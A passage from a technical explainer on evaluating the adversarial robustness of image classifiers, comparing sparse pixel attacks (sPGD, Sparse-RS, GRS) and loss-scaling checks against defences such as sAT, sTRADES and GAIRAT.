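| After unprojected sPGD | 750 | 157 | 58 |
| After projected sPGD | 736 | 92 | 49 |
| After Sparse-RS | 352 | 63 | 47 |
| Sparse-RS alone | 352 | 72 | 109 |

On sAT, unprojected sPGD breaks 95 images and projected sPGD breaks 14 more. Sparse-RS then breaks 384 of the remaining 736, and alone it would have reached the same total. On PORT, Sparse-RS breaks only two more images after sPGD, and alone it would have left more than twice as many unbroken as the full sequence does. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of network they are testing needs both types of attack.

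The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but not the final count. If an sPGD iteration takes as much computation as three forward passes, the two sPGD runs on sAT need the equivalent of at least 44.6 million forward passes for the images they fail to break. Sparse-RS then needs between 3.5 and 7.4 million. Running Sparse-RS first would reduce the total from at least 48 million to at most 30 million, because only 352 images would go on to sPGD. Starting with Sparse-RS therefore makes sense when the defence was trained on sPGD.

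### Proposing with the gradient and accepting by the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* builds GRS on the same acceptance rule as Sparse-RS but lets the gradient decide which swaps to try. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at the current image. For each unchanged pixel $i$, GRS estimates how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its most harmful colour:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\, r_{ic}.$$

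Here $r_{ic}$ is how far channel $c$ can move in the harmful direction. It equals $1 - x_{ic}$ if $g_{ic}$ is negative and $x_{ic}$ if $g_{ic}$ is positive.

Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the margin's gradients for them are −1, 0.5 and 0.2. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, lowering green to 0 by 0.45, and lowering blue to 0 by 0.1. The pixel's score is the sum of these, 1.35. If GRS picks the pixel, it makes the pixel pure red.

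For each changed pixel $j$, with colour change $v_j$, GRS estimates how much the pixel contributes at the moment:

$$\kappa_j = -\sum_c g_{jc}\,v_{jc}.$$

Pixels with a low $\kappa_j$ are candidates for removal. GRS standardises the scores in each ranking to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then draws pixels at random rather than always taking the top-ranked ones. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to $\exp(z/T)$, where $z$ is its standardised score (with the sign reversed for removals). A lower temperature $T$ makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. GRS uses $T = 4$ for additions, so a pixel four standard deviations above the mean is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 55 times at $T = 1$.

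GRS uses $T = 1$ for removals, because the gradient often gives a better estimate for pixels already in the perturbation. On four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the gradient's estimate and the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

After a failed swap, the gradient is unchanged, so using it again would select many of the same pixels. GRS therefore excludes the pixels it has just tried until a swap succeeds or too few candidates remain.

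GRS's acceptance rule matters far more than its use of the gradient. On sTRADES at 20 pixels, GRS reduces robust accuracy to 58.0%. If it accepts every swap, robust accuracy is 87.2%, which makes it a weaker attack than either variant of sPGD. Removing all use of the gradient from an earlier version of GRS raised robust accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.8%. This is the best evidence that sPGD fails on sTRADES mainly because it never checks whether an update has helped.

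The next table gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column counts an image as broken if either attack broke it.

| Network | Pixels | sAA | GRS | sAA or GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GD | 20 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PORT ($\ell_2$) | 20 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
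| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight of the paper's 18 main settings and significantly weaker in one (PORT). The other nine showed no significant difference.

A full GRS run takes up to 30,000 forward passes per image, and sAA takes up to 70,000. On an Nvidia L40 graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the three parts of sAA took 527 to 699 seconds in total. This timing comparison favours GRS, because all three parts of sAA ran on every image instead of each part running only on the images that earlier parts had failed to break. With roughly the same computation as sAA, the earlier version of GRS was significantly stronger on eight of 13 CIFAR-10 settings and weaker on one.

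GRS is a good choice if there is time for only one attack, but running sAA as well breaks more images. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. Even together, they leave sTRADES with 56.3% accuracy, well above the 46.9% that Zhong and Liu's patches left within the same budget.

### More iterations, restarts and another loss

When a defence appears strong, the easiest check is to run the same attack for longer or from new starting points. If this causes more errors, the first run was too short. On sTRADES, the robust accuracy measured by the earlier version of GRS fell from 58.0% to 55.3% when the attack ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps lowered it to 55.8%. Zhong and Liu also found that Sparse-RS was still breaking new images after 10,000 iterations, so published robust accuracies that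 depend on it are somewhat too high.

If nothing more turns up, the conclusion is much weaker, as a defence against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations shows. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which makes adversarial training concentrate on images close to the decision boundary. It estimates the distance by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps an image withstands before the network errs. One version gives an image's loss the weight

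$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - 2\kappa/K\right)\right)\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of PGD steps in the training attack and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, the weight is almost 1 for an image that fails at once, 0.5 for one that withstands five steps, and 0.00005 for one that withstands all ten. The idea is to save the network's limited capacity for the images that need it most.

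Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested this training method on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. They note that even 200 PGD iterations with very small steps hardly reduce its robust accuracy. Restarts lower it slightly more, from 53.8% under 20 PGD steps to 50.3% under five runs of 40 steps, which is still above the 46.1% of ordinary adversarial training.

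Hitaj and colleagues then changed the loss by multiplying the network's scores by a constant before the softmax, but only while computing the attack. The constant doesn't change the predicted class, so every error the attack finds is also an error of the original network. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. FAT is friendly adversarial training, which trains on perturbations that only just cause an error.

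| Training method | 20 steps | 5 runs of 40 steps | 20 steps, scores × 10 | 5 runs of 40 steps, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.7 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| FAT | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| GAIRAT | 53.8 | 50.3 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

Scaling makes the attack weaker on the first two networks and stronger on GAIRAT. GAIRAT ranks last instead of first, at 43.3%, when the networks are compared by their lowest figures. The unscaled results come from the original papers and the scaled ones from Hitaj and colleagues' own runs, so small differences could have other causes. But Hitaj and colleagues tried scaling constants from 0.01 to 100, and the attack on GAIRAT was strongest at 10.

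They attribute the drop to a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so increasing the gradient's magnitude makes no difference unless some entries would otherwise round to zero. A change in the gradient's direction may matter more. The cross-entropy gradient pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and eight other classes 0. The runner-up then receives only 22% of the total push on the wrong classes. If the attacker multiplies the scores by 10, the runner-up's share rises to 99.7%, and the attack concentrates on the class it is most likely to reach.

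*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found a similar weakness in GAIRAT and in MAIL, another method that reweights training images. Robust accuracy tended to fall as the constant multiplying the scores grew. But on the paper's own defence, AutoAttack was stronger than PGD with scaled scores, so trying several constants does not replace running a full set of attacks. AutoAttack includes a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it.

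Changing the loss has so far revealed less when attacks are limited by a pixel budget. Replacing the loss in the earlier version of GRS with plain cross-entropy changed robust accuracy on sTRADES by only 0.2 points. If a new loss breaks more images, the earlier robust accuracy was too high, but similar results from several losses don't confirm the figure, because the same misleading gradient may affect them all.

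### A black-box attack

A black-box attack such as Sparse-RS needs no gradient, so it can find errors even when every gradient attack fails for the same reason. If it fools the network on images that a white-box attack missed, the robust accuracy measured with the white-box attack is too high, but the network's gradients aren't necessarily the cause.

Zhong and Liu attribute Sparse-RS's lead over sPGD to gradient masking, both on the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks and on those trained on few-pixel perturbations. The measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest two different causes. On GD, swaps proposed with the gradient succeeded 2.2 times as often as random ones just before the 1,000th step of a search, and GRS left fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS (4.6% against 7.2%). The gradient was therefore useful there, but sPGD used it poorly. On sAT and sTRADES,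 gradient-based swaps succeeded only 0.9 and 0.8 times as often as random ones, which fits gradient masking much better. Even so, GRS beat Sparse-RS on sTRADES by 3.4 points, so tests of individual swaps don't capture everything a search can learn from the gradient. The paper doesn't explain this result.

A black-box attack that finds no new adversarial examples doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because its search may be too slow. For example, when attacks could change 100 pixels per image on the ImageNet XCiT, the black-box Sparse-RS left 34.0% robust accuracy, while the gradient-based projected sPGD left 15.9%.

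The choice of black-box attack matters most when gradients are impractical to compute. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run 50 steps of gradient descent for each prediction and repeat the process 1,000 times. Computing an input gradient therefore takes too much computation, so their creators relied on black-box attacks. With a budget of 12 pixels, the Pointwise attack left ABS with 69% of 100 test images correctly classified and Binary ABS with 77%. When Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS, accuracy fell to 45% for ABS and 49% for Binary ABS.

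### A larger budget

An attacker who can change every pixel can replace the picture with one of a different class, so true robust accuracy must fall to almost zero as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy stays high, the attack is failing. The next table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Pixels | sAT, projected sPGD | sAT, Sparse-RS | GD, projected sPGD | GD, Sparse-RS |
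|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4 | 73.0 | 52.8 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 31.3 | 24.9 |
| 15 | 77.8 | 47.2 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 75.4 | 35.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 72.0 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

On sAT, increasing the budget sixfold gains projected sPGD only 8.4 points, compared with 53.5 for Sparse-RS. Projected sPGD's small gain alone would be a warning, but not proof, that the defence only misleads the gradient, since sAT was trained on changes to 120 pixels and might really have withstood changes to 30. Increasing the budget to several hundred pixels would settle the question without a second attack.

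An attack that passes this check can still be unreliable at small budgets. On GD, projected sPGD reduces accuracy to nearly zero at 30 pixels, but at 20 pixels it leaves 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for sAA and GRS together.

Some researchers look for warning signs in the path of an attack as well as in its final result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every PGD step against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss rose in much the same way on both and ended only 0.05 apart, but at an attack budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

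Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks were about equally robust (72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy), so similar curves are to be expected. The study shows that a diagnostic taken at one budget may not predict robustness at another, which is a good reason to test several budgets.

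Its results on gradient direction are more informative. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 on the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.20 on the other. The abstract describes the two networks as similar in this respect, which doesn't fit these figures. The network with the less stable gradients was the more robust one, so unstable gradients alone don't establish gradient masking. Durgule ran only PGD, on one small architecture. A black-box attack would be needed to find out whether PGD missed any errors.

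Durgule prefers to count the steps before each image fails, and reports that this separates the networks clearly. A large difference is unlikely at a budget of 0.1, because about 85% and 89% of the images that each network originally classified correctly withstood even three restarts. Step counts also share the main weakness of the loss curves, since an image that PGD never breaks may still be easy for another attack.

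### An attack designed for the defence

The checks so far use attacks that work on any network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Scaling the scores is a simple example, because Hitaj and colleagues chose it after noticing that GAIRAT reweights the loss and that cross-entropy is sensitive to scale.

Neither of the papers that test sAT and sTRADES with Sparse-RS includes a comparable attack on them. Since the gradient ranks pixels in the wrong order on these networks, an attacker might try reversing the ranking. This may not work, because GRS follows the ranking loosely and still does better on sTRADES than a version that picks pixels uniformly.

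Patches are a more promising starting point. An attacker could run sPGD with patches that fit within the pixel budget, then run GRS on each image where this fails, using the best patch as the initial perturbation. The combined attack would succeed on at least as many images as the patch attack alone.

A fixed sequence of attacks such as sAA also becomes less reliable once defenders train against the attacks in it. For this reason, sPGD is already much less useful for evaluating sAT and sTRADES. Sparse-RS is harder to train against because it is weak in short runs, and Zhong and Liu report that training with 20 iterations of it gave trivial robustness. GRS could be a more practical training attack. If a defence were trained with it, a GRS evaluation of that defence would be as suspect as an sPGD evaluation of sAT.

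When an adaptive attack fails, it has ruled out only the weakness that its designer had in mind.
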